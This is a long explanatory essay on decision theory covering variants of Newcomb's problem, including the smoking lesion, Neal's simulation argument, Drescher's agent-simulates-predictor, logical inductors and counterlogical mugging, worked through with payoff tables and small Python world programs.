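The program leaves out how the lesion makes people smoke. The lesion might give them an urge to smoke, in which case the last call becomes agent(urge), and the agent can tell from its input whether it probably has the lesion. Since Susan already knows about her urge, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT can recommend smoking too. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

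Neal prefers a version in which the lesion affects how people decide. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, while people without it tend to follow one that recommends abstaining. In an extreme form, the program would call cdt_agent() if the lesion is present and edt_agent() if it is absent. Each function then appears in only one of the two runs, and smoking adds 1,000 in that run. If a person isn't sure which rule she follows, her decision to smoke would still be evidence that she has the lesion.

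Ahmed finds it absurd that the lesion would work this way, since it should also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone knows about it. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people would all use the correct rule. Neal answers that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how often careful people get decision theory wrong. He compares the case to finding that people who decide rationally get cancer more often, where few of us would try to avoid cancer by making decisions we considered irrational.

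### Who supplied the statistics?

A program that looks up a number doesn't show where the number came from. Nationality may predict choices without involving the agent's reasoning, but Neal's statistics come from people who were deciding whether to take one box or two. His predictor must give them the same description of the problem, with the same R, that later participants will receive. If some of them ran the agent's decision procedure, they ran it on the same input, and the statistics depend on its output.

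Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers in the agent's category, and a fraction s of that category runs agent(). Changing the agent's output from 2 to 1 then raises both the share of one-boxers and the chance of finding the million by s. One-boxing is better if s × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, so it is enough for slightly more than one person in a thousand in the category to run agent(). This is true even though the program for the agent's own choice contains only one visible call.

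Neal's *impersonal* Newcomb problem makes the issue clearer. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone if most people in the population take one box, and for nobody if most take two. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R. If you start with equal confidence in both possibilities and consider yourself typical, then after choosing one box your probability that most people do the same is

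0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

The same holds if you choose two boxes, so EDT recommends one box whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal again recommends two boxes, because your choice doesn't affect what the rest of the population did. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election are closer to this problem than to the standard one.

Suppose that 40% of the population always take one box, 40% always take two, and the remaining 20% run agent(). If agent() returns 1, 60% take one box and everyone finds the million. If it returns 2, only 40% take one box and everyone finds an empty box. We can truthfully tell participants that the share taking one box is either 0.6 or 0.4, as Neal's set-up requires. An agent that traces every consequence of its output will take one box for $1,000,000 instead of two for $1,000.

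Neal's account doesn't show that real people share a procedure to this extent. Two people may both take one box because they grew up with the same religion or the same schoolteacher, and their reasoning may have little else in common. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagined that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and take two boxes because of it. If a Scot who has read it supposes that she takes one box, she might reasonably suppose that the other readers do too. But a change in the choices of 10% of Scots may not be enough to alter the prediction.

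### Does the verdict jump between similar predictors?

MacAskill objects that a theory like FDT has to draw a sharp line between statistical regularities and predictions, where none exists. In his example, a physical process S, such as a lesion, makes people take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. If another agent instead looks at S, works out that it leads to one-boxing, and puts the money in the box, that agent is making a prediction, so FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. MacAskill finds this arbitrary, because the money still depends on S. He also imagines making S gradually more complicated until it becomes a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

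The first example may not involve a jump. Whether S determines the money directly or through a person who looks at S, the program reads S to fill the box and calls agent() only once, for the choice. A theory that follows the program therefore recommends taking both boxes in either case, unless the person also works out what the agent would decide or S itself depends on the agent's decision procedure.

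MacAskill discusses Demski's suggestion that FDT could accept two-boxing against predictors of this kind. He thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor had run a simulation. A commenter on his post accepted that loss and proposed that one-boxing is right only in *functional* Newcomb problems, in which the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, and not in *evidential* ones, in which the choice is evidence of the prediction.

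The gradual series is harder to answer. The same commenter replied that every theory that picks the best option has sudden switches. If one act is worth 1 and another is worth 0.999, a very small change can reverse the advice. CDT has such switches too, for example when a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in and someone slightly changes the coin's bias.

This reply works if the link between agent and predictor weakens gradually. The advantage of one-boxing is the margin × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which changes smoothly and is zero at a margin of 0.001, so near that point the agent's choice hardly matters. But MacAskill's objection targets a theory in which a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't. The margin could then jump from 0 to 1, and the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. If the agent didn't know where the line between running and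 not running its algorithm falls, it would spread its confidence over the possible positions, and the expected advantage would change gradually, but that doesn't explain why there should be a line.

To meet the objection fully, a defender needs to explain how strongly a process depends on a decision when the process only partly resembles the agent's reasoning. The commenter agreed that defining this kind of dependence is a "grave difficulty", though he thought CDT and EDT would eventually face it too. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, concedes that FDT may be under-defined and sketches a more precise variant meant to avoid the problems MacAskill and Schwarz identified.

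## What happens when agent and predictor have limited time to reason about each other?

Most of the predictors so far ran the agent function and waited for its answer. If the agent also ran the predictor, each function would keep calling the other and neither would finish. At least one of them has to take a shortcut, such as using a general argument about what the other will do. The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses such a shortcut and the agent does worse because it has the computing power for a full run. Slepnev published it in May 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name "Agent simulates predictor".

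### An agent that can run its predictor

The predictor looks for a short proof that the agent will take one box, and fills the large box only if it finds one:

```python
def predictor():
    return 1 if has_proof("agent() == 1", SHORT) else 2

def world():
    prediction = predictor()
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
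```

The function has_proof goes through every proof up to the given length and reports whether any of them proves the statement. The agent is Slepnev's proof searcher from 2010 with a far higher limit, so high that a complete record of predictor()'s run is among the proofs it examines. In effect, the agent has time to run the predictor and see what it returns. It then knows what is in the large box:

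| predictor() returns | Proved value of one box | Proved value of both boxes | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both |
| 2 | $0 | $1,000 | both |

The agent takes both boxes in either case. But the top row can't occur, because predictor() returns 1 only after proving that the agent takes one box, and a sound proof system never proves a falsehood. So predictor() returns 2, the large box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

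The predictor above expects two-boxing by default, but a weak predictor can also prove that the agent will two-box if it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. Whatever sum X the large box holds, the agent will find out and prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000. The predictor's argument is short even though the agent's search is enormously long.

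An agent whose entire code is `return 1` would get $1,000,000, because the proof that it takes one box is only a line or two long. Dai's agent was meant to do as well. Although it doesn't use observations to rule out possibilities, it still rules them out by calculation. If it runs the predictor, it learns what the boxes contain and treats the contents as the same whichever action it considers, much as an EDT agent does when the boxes are transparent.

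It is debatable whether the problem is fair, because the payoff depends on how easily others can prove what the agent will do, as well as on what it does. An agent might take one box after a calculation so complicated that no short proof of its choice exists, and it would then find the large box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* raises a different doubt about a similar model. The agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The post still calls the result worrying, because the agent proves that one-boxing would yield $0 but doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000. One might have expected it to prove neither statement, or to prove both, the second spuriously.

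### Deciding before looking

The agent would gain by replacing its own code with `return 1` before it starts to calculate. The theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself doesn't cover this case, because Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects an agent's payoff. That assumption fails here, since simpler code makes the proof shorter, which can be worth a million dollars to the agent.

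Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its time, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. One way to write this is:

```python
def agent():
    if has_proof("agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000", BRIEF):
        return 1
    return long_search()
```

Call the statement in quotation marks Q. If Q has a proof within the brief limit, the agent finds it and returns 1. As long as SHORT is sufficiently larger than BRIEF, the predictor can use that proof to show that the agent returns 1, so it fills the box and Q is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so Löb's theorem implies that Q has a proof. The theorem that cost an agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem earns this one a million. (Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, so a full argument needs a version for proofs of limited length, and limits large enough for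 it to apply.)

The remedy works only if the brief search is short enough for the predictor to follow and long enough to find the proof. An agent that faces several predictors may need a different limit for each. Deciding early can also lead to worse choices in ordinary problems. Suppose $100 is behind one of two doors, and a long calculation shows which. An agent that chooses at once gets $50 on average, while one that calculates first gets $100.

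Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, set out to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. One post in this series, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, examines when such an agent should wait. The usual argument for waiting is that the agent can then pick whichever action looks best in the light of what it has learned. The argument relies on a further assumption, which the post calls its most dubious:

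value of choosing A now ≤ expected later estimate of A's value

For each door, both sides are $50. In Drescher's problem, a quick and visible decision to take one box is worth $1,000,000, but an agent that has run the predictor will estimate that one-boxing is worth $0. In the general case the post describes, a fairly dumb opponent can see the commitments an agent makes now but can't match its own action to what the agent will decide later.

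Less exotic negotiations could have the same structure. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* describes a small agent that will cooperate with a powerful one only if it can see that the powerful agent will rely on quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent instead simulates the small one and sees it defect, the powerful agent will defect too, and do worse than if it had acted on its early, simple beliefs about game theory.

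A compromise is for the agent to choose a policy early, including how it will use later calculations. The agent could resolve to take one box whatever predictor() returns, but to open whichever door the long calculation favours. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a post on this kind of approach, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

Choosing the policy takes the most computation. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* considers an agent that receives an observation and acts in each of n rounds. With two possible observations, two actions and ten rounds, the agent may have to act on 1,023 histories, and the number of policies is 2 to the power of 1,023, which has 308 digits. If results of calculations also count as observations, the agent has even more histories to plan for.

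### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent with little time often can't prove what its actions will lead to, so it has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describe an agent that takes $5 instead of $1,000 because of such probabilities.

The agent's function assigned 99% probability to a payoff of 1 for action 1 and 99% to a payoff of 5 for action 2. Suppose it assigned the remaining 1% to a payoff of 5 for action 1 and a payoff of 1 for action 2. Under these probabilities, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 for action 1 and 4.96 for action 2. If the function had instead assigned the last 1% for action 1 to its true payoff of 1,000, that action's expected payoff would have been 10.99, and the agent would have correctly chosen action 1.

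The commenter had hoped to select good probability functions by penalising them for giving probability to false statements. But once the agent has taken action 2, every implication that starts with "agent() == 1" is true, so the penalty can't detect the error. A reply concluded that Dai's mathematical intuition module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". Another commenter had discussed the module with Dai and come to think it couldn't work, because a proof that it worked would have to assume the module is better behaved than our actual mathematical intuition.

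### Learning from bets about mathematics

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve those probabilities over time. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. The price of a share is the claim's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no trader in a broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the late digits of pi have no pattern that these traders can exploit, the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles near 10% for large n. An inductor can also learn that a program's outputs always fall within a certain range well before it could check them all.

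*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the problem of untaken actions returns in this market. In the five-and-ten problem, a trader can bet that the result will be terrible if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, the market cancels the bet and returns the money. A trader with most of the market's wealth can therefore indefinitely keep the agent from taking the $10 without losing money.

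If the agent occasionally acts at random, it gets the missing evidence and learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. But this can fail when the environment contains a predictor with the same knowledge and computing power as the agent. In the post's example, the agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to take the $5. For instance, the agent might keep the bill it takes and also receive $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the $5.

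Suppose the agent starts by taking the $5 with 99% probability, and the predictor knows this. The agent gets $5 + $99 = $104 when it takes the $5 and $10 + $99 = $109 when it randomly takes the $10, since the predictor can't tell when a random action is coming. The agent therefore learns to prefer the $10, and the predictor changes its prediction to match. Once the agent takes the $10 with 99% probability, it gets about $11. Like the security guard who steals at random, the agent has learned only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which differs from what happens when it takes that action regularly. It learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an imitator of similar power by the same process.

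A much stronger predictor removes this difficulty because it can also foresee the random actions. The agent then gets the large reward when it tries the $5, so it learns to take the $5.

One commenter on the post observed that agents with a halting oracle can solve the five-and-ten problem, so the first obstacle seemed to come from the approximation rather than the ideal. Another agreed that ideas from proof search would help in that example. But the inductor was meant for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to.

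### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging needs an event that could have gone either way. Omega can replace the coin with a mathematical fact that neither it nor the agent has worked out yet. In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, which calls this counterlogical mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a certain digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, it pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. Using the third digit and a starting balance of $10, the program is:

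```python
def world():
    balance = 10
    if digit_of_pi(3) % 2 == 0:
        if agent("even") == "pay":
            balance -= 10
    else:
        if agent("even") == "pay":
            balance += 100
    return balance
```

Pi begins 3.14, so the third digit is 4 and only the first branch can run. The program returns 0 if the agent's policy is to pay and 10 if its policy is to refuse. When a coin determined the branch, the agent could average over two runs of the program. Here the code determines the branch, so the agent can be uncertain about it only if it hasn't finished calculating the digit.

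If h is the agent's probability that the digit is even, paying has an expected advantage of 100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h dollars. Suppose the agent calculates pi by Archimedes' method, comparing a circle with polygons drawn just inside and just outside it. More sides give a narrower range for pi. If the agent treats every value in the range as equally likely, its probabilities develop as follows:

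| Sides of the polygons | Pi lies between | Probability that the third digit is even | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1058 and 3.2154 | 0.494 | $46 |
| 24 | 3.1326 and 3.1597 | 0.370 | $59 |
| 48 | 3.1394 and 3.1461 | 0.904 | $0.60 |
| 96 | 3.1410 and 3.1427 | 1 | −$10 |

An updateless agent is supposed to use its prior, but each row could be the prior of an agent that stopped calculating at that point. The code for world() is the same for every row, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

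After a coin toss, a Bayesian agent can at least return to the probabilities it had before the toss. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* argues that an inductor's beliefs don't have this structure, so there is no prior to return to in the same sense. Its test case is a mugging in which the agent knows a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that a very powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent chooses between $5 and $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would take the $5 on a 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1. An agent that learns from its inductor takes the $10 in both cases, because on a 0 it has nothing left to gain from the prediction, and on a 1 it can't affect what it would have done on a 0.

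The post compares this to poker and to keeping secrets. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though this does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do know one. *Universal Inductors* defined inductors that assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits. These inductors look more like an ordinary prior, but according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, they don't solve the problem either.

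### How long may the earlier self think?

Most people would probably keep their $10 if Omega used the third digit of pi instead of a coin toss. According to *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, paying is intuitive with the trillionth digit, since the case seems no different from a coin toss. An agent that knows only six digits would want to commit now to paying when Omega uses a distant digit, even if it later learns that digit. Otherwise it would do worse at such problems as it learned more.

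The post proposes that the earlier self may think about a question for a time proportional to the question's length. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so the agent gets only slightly more time for the second question than for the first. That is far too little to calculate the digit, so the agent pays. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer as soon as it has read the number, so it refuses to pay. If Omega takes months to name the billionth digit by counting out "1 + 1 + 1 …", the agent may use those months to calculate the digit and keep its money.

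A reader objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether the agent trusts Omega not to have done it beforehand and whether Omega would really have paid. Trust does matter, since an Omega that already knew the digits could offer the bet only on even digits. But an agent that fully trusts Omega still has to choose a row of the table.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* instead proposes that the agent judge effects on branches that didn't happen using the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that could still make a commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. If the agent had heard Omega's offer before it started on pi, this rule would seem to select the row with 48 sides, where paying is better by 60 cents. But the agent may break the commitment if acting on present knowledge turns out to be much more important than the earlier self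 expected.

Both answers assume that the earlier self had a sensible opinion to consult. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent has to think of new ones. Diffractor raises a related objection in the opening post, which is that UDT 1.1 needs a prior that already describes how the world responds to every policy. Problem statements include this information with no account of its source. No algorithm could learn all such worlds, since one of them might reward a single policy out of the 308-digit number of policies and punish all the others. Diffractor therefore restricts the kinds of world the agent must handle.

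The agent can also save effort by not tracing every effect of its choices. For example, it may know that refusing to reveal secrets tends to help without knowing in which situations it helps. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent estimates how each situation affects overall expected utility instead of recording how each situation affects every other. This reduces how many numbers the ten-round agent must store from roughly two million to roughly two thousand.

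A standard logical inductor can't supply these estimates on request. Its traders can base a bet on the price of any other claim, so the inductor has to compute all its current prices together, and early on it has prices for relatively few claims. Diffractor's alternative is like a hotel with infinitely many floors, with claims of length n on floor n. Traders can use prices only from their own floor or lower ones, and only from the same day or earlier, so each price takes a finite calculation. They carry their money up from floor to floor, so they can't overspend even though there are infinitely many claims to bet on.

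The agent can then ask what its earlier self would have thought about a claim it never considered. Diffractor called this a critical step but still couldn't plug a logical inductor into the decision algorithm. The series was supposed to have ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but in December 2025 its page listed only the first five.

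## Does treating the predictor as a simulation change Newcomb's problem?

A predictor with enough time can run the agent's whole decision procedure before it fills the box. The world program for Newcomb's problem then calls the agent twice:

```python
    prediction = agent()
    choice = agent()
```

Both calls have the same blank input, so an agent deliberating inside this program can't tell from its input whether its answer will become `prediction` or `choice`. It could understand its decision in three ways:

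| What the agent takes itself to be choosing | What it holds fixed | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The result of the second call, which it knows is the real choice | The prediction | −$1,000 |
| The result of one call, without knowing which | The result of the other call | $499,500 |
| What agent() returns at both calls | Nothing | $999,000 |

In the middle row, the agent gives each call a probability of ½. Taking one box instead of two loses $1,000 if the agent's answer becomes `choice`, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it becomes `prediction`. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

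An agent that is unsure whether it is being called for the prediction or for the physical choice can still follow causal decision theory, since in either case it varies one call and holds the other fixed. Cooper and colleagues explain that such an agent can influence either its physical choice or the prediction, but not both. An agent that chooses what the function returns influences both.

All three calculations correctly use the payoffs that the code assigns to each pair of answers, but the code doesn't determine which calculation fits the agent's situation.

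### Could you be the simulation?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers himself a one-boxer. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he writes that the real problem is to explain how one-boxing could be rational when the million is already in the box or not. His explanation starts from the difficulty of the prediction, since you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. He calls the predictor's task "you-complete", after the term in the theory of computation for a problem in a class whose solution would let you solve every other problem in that class. He thinks a reliable predictor must have a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. While you deliberate, you might be that copy, and your decision would then affect the prediction "in an ordinary, causal way".

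Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes a similar argument. He had written a paper on the idea some twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and he credits Aaronson with proposing it independently in a 2005 blog post. The argument relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an accurate simulation of your thoughts is conscious, and you can't know that you aren't the simulation. Taking one box then costs the real you at most $1,000 and may bring in $1,000,000.

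CDT can recommend taking one box even if you think you are probably real. If s is your probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one box when s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, or when s is above 1/1001. A causal theorist who takes both boxes therefore has to be more than 99.9% sure of being the real participant.

Neal also uses the simulation to answer Nozick's argument about a friend who can see into both boxes but isn't allowed to speak. You know that whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both. Neal replies that you may be in a simulation that doesn't include the friend, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box. The second point seems to require a friend who is as uncertain as you are about whether you are in a simulation. A friend who knew you were the real participant would still advise taking both,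 but you can't assume you have such a friend without also assuming that you are real.

### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

Neal develops the argument in much more detail in his 2026 paper. He thinks that a predictor can reach modest accuracy by sorting people into categories, but that it must simulate their thoughts to reach, say, 99.99%. Some people waver, and their choice may depend on whether a memory surfaces or their pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor has to simulate the room as well as the person. It could run the simulation on a fast computer while the participant walks to the room with the boxes. It could also slow down time for the participant with a strong gravitational field, though Neal calls this utterly impractical.

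Physics may not allow a simulation that good. In classical physics, a predictor could measure every molecule with any precision without disturbing the participant. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether human thought depends only on features coarse enough to measure. Neal suspects that a simulation could be conscious and quite similar to the participant, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

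Neal also asks whether a problem with such a predictor is still Newcomb's problem. One of his conditions is that participants know the set-up and, while they deliberate, ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about it. People who may be simulations can't be confident that the predictor has already filled the box. If this breaks the condition, on his view nobody can pose Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor. If it doesn't, he argues that both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. Either way, one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor no longer supports EDT over CDT, even though the intuition for one-boxing is strongest there.

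The argument depends on a theory of consciousness. Neal allows that a detailed simulation might have no experiences at all. In that case, you would know from having experiences that you weren't the simulation, and Neal would take both boxes, as he would if the prediction came from statistics. The world program is the same whether or not the first call produces a conscious being. Someone who chooses what agent() returns at both calls can therefore ignore whether the simulation is conscious, but what Neal's causal theorist should do depends on it.

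He sets aside the further worry that a person who may be simulated has little reason to trust the rest of the story, since there might be no real participant and no money.

### The value of one box to someone who may be simulated

Neal assumes that the simulated participant cares about the real one's winnings, and lists what the real participant receives in each case:

| | You are real, and the simulation took one | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real you takes one | You are simulated, and the real you takes both |
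|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking one box instead of both loses $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are simulated, so neither act is better in every case. These amounts don't depend on what the other version of you does. A CDT agent can therefore average them, which gives a gain of $499,500 from taking one box, whatever the predictor's accuracy R.

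An EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence of what the other version does. With probability R, both versions make the same choice, and the real participant gets $1,000,000 if both take one box or $1,000 if both take two. With probability 1 − R, they choose differently. The real participant then gets either $0 or $1,001,000, depending on which of the two you are, for an average of $500,500. So:

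value of taking one box = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

value of taking both = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

The difference is 999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure. Neal explains that each of the two versions of you contributes $499,500 by taking one box. If both take one box instead of two, the total gain is 2 × 499,500 = $999,000, which is also the difference between the two policies in the world program.

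CDT's gain is the same at every R because, in this calculation, the predictor always acts on the simulation's answer, and errors arise only when the real participant chooses differently. In his 2006 paper, Neal mentions a careless assistant who makes mistakes after an accurate simulation. Suppose the assistant does the opposite of what the simulation calls for with probability 1 − R. One-boxing by the simulated participant then raises the chance of the million from 1 − R to R, so CDT's expected gain is

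½ × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000

This is positive when R is above 0.5005, the accuracy at which one-boxing also becomes the better policy.

### Whose money does the simulation care about?

The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down once it has an answer, so a simulated participant will never spend the money and can do nothing to change its fate. If you care only about yourself, you should therefore decide as if you were real, since your choice affects you only in that case. Neal accepts that CDT would then again recommend taking both boxes and EDT taking one.

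He doesn't think this indifference is realistic, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and it is never sure that it isn't the real participant. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about the person they are now has no reason to care about their future self either. This comparison isn't exact, because a future self continues from the present one, while the simulation and the real participant share only a past. Neal's 2006 paper mentions that the two would also have the same goal if the participant had intended all along to give the money to charity.

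A shared goal is harder to assume in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twin is a person with winnings of her own. Suppose an agent cares about the one payoff that the program returns, whichever call it is in. Cooperating lowers that payoff by 2 if the agent's answer becomes `mine` and raises it by 3 if the answer becomes `twins`. If the two are equally likely, cooperating raises the expected payoff by ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5. But a selfish twin gets 2 more by defecting, whichever twin she is, so not knowing which she is gives her no reason to cooperate.

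This may help explain why the philosopher David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, didn't think simulation changed the problem. In 1979 he argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, because each prisoner can serve as a simulation of the other. In a passage Neal quotes, Lewis calls simulation the best kind of predictive process. To predict whether he will take his thousand dollars, someone could copy him atom for atom, place the copy in a replica of his situation, and "see whether my replica takes his thousand". Neal finds it strange that several philosophers have described such a predictor without noticing that the participant might be the replica.

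But Lewis's replica has a thousand dollars of his own to take. If the original and the replica each keep what they take and care only about their own money, each gains $1,000 by taking it, and neither needs to know which one he is to decide. If the replica cares only about what the original receives, the $499,500 calculation applies. So Lewis and Neal could both be right about the cases they have in mind.

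### Mugging and insurance

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, extends the argument to counterfactual mugging and finds that a CDT agent would pay. In Dai's program for this problem, Omega runs agent("heads") only when the coin has landed tails. An agent that receives the input "heads" may therefore be the real agent after heads or Omega's simulation after tails. If it gives each a probability of ½ and cares about the real agent's balance, paying is worth $4,950. This equals the ex ante value, but the agent no longer has to care about a run that it knows it isn't in. The post doesn't claim that a pure CDT agent would really reason this way, and it describes some of the assumptions as more reasonable than others.

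Neal also applies the argument to Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
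|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that it was right. Taking one box and betting that it was wrong also pays $50 more than taking both and betting that it was right. A CDT agent that compares whole plans will therefore plan to bet against the predictor. But after taking the box or boxes, it will prefer to bet on the predictor if R is above 0.75. It also has trouble choosing between the two plans that bet against the predictor, because leaning towards either one changes what it thinks the predictor expected and makes the other look better.

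The conflict disappears if you may be a simulation, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to put in the $100. Suppose you expect the other version of you to take one box and bet that the prediction was right. Averaged over being real and being simulated, the same plan gets you $125, while the others get you $100, −$25 and $50, in the order of the table, so you have no reason to switch. If you expected the other version to follow any of the other plans, you would have a reason not to follow it yourself. CDT and EDT then agree on taking one box and betting on the predictor. However, Neal doubts that a simulation could stay accurate for someone who keeps changing their mind, since that could amplify even a tiny error.

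### Several imperfect simulations

A predictor that can't simulate a person exactly might run several simulations with some randomness in each, then go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three simulations, which looks like this as code:

```python
def world():
    votes = [agent(), agent(), agent()]
    prediction = 1 if votes.count(1) >= 2 else 2
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
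    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and makes a fresh random draw at each call. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The expected payoff is then

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p)

An agent that always takes one box gets exactly $1,000,000. If it takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, it will sometimes collect an extra $1,000, and two simulations will hardly ever both take both boxes, which would leave the $1,000,000 box empty. The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when the probability p of taking one box is about 0.99983.

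The gain is only eight cents, but the agent would choose the same p from the inside. It has a ¼ chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. It has a ¾ chance of being one of the simulations, and its answer then decides the majority only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

This is zero at the same p, so the agent has no reason to regret either outcome of the random draw. Neal concludes that we shouldn't treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always make the same choice, an idea he thinks underlies some arguments for one-boxing. The example is consistent with a weaker version of that idea, since all four calls still follow the same policy, and comparing whole policies gives the same p.

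### When the participant is a program

Simulation is much easier if the participant is an AI running on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor can copy the AI's state, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and get a perfect prediction. Neal treats this as a different problem because Newcomb's problem is about how humans should decide. He doesn't assume that both problems have the same answer.

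One difficulty is deciding how many conscious beings there are. If two computers run the same program in identical environments, perhaps there are two, but then a single computer that does every operation twice to catch errors might also contain two. If there is only one, it is unclear whether a barely visible difference in some colours between the environments would make a second. Neal leaves these questions open. They matter for the $499,500 calculation, which requires an agent that could be either of two beings. If both calls produce a single being, it is unclear what the agent would be uncertain about. It could still work out what follows if agent() returns 1 at both calls.

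The simulated and real environments might also differ enough for the participant to notice. A simulated participant who notices a flaw in the surroundings should take one box, and the real participant, who sees no flaw, should take both. In code, the calls become agent("flaw") and agent("no flaw"), and the policy that returns 1 for the first input and 2 for the second gets $1,001,000. Neal points out that the predictor would then no longer be accurate.

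### Predictors that do not run the agent

In 2006, Neal argued that anyone who wants to treat Newcomb's problem as a paradox should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. This is easy for simple programs. The proof-searching predictor in Drescher's problem can prove what an agent whose entire code is `return 1` will do, without running the code or creating a second chooser.

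An agent facing this predictor can be sure it is making the real choice, because no other call exists. The argument from simulation therefore gives a causal theorist no reason to take one box. An agent that considers what its function returns can still take one box, since the proof exists only if the function returns 1. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction even without a simulation, because the prediction behaves exactly as the agent does. Their suggestion requires a broader view of what an agent could be than the claim that simulated people are conscious does.

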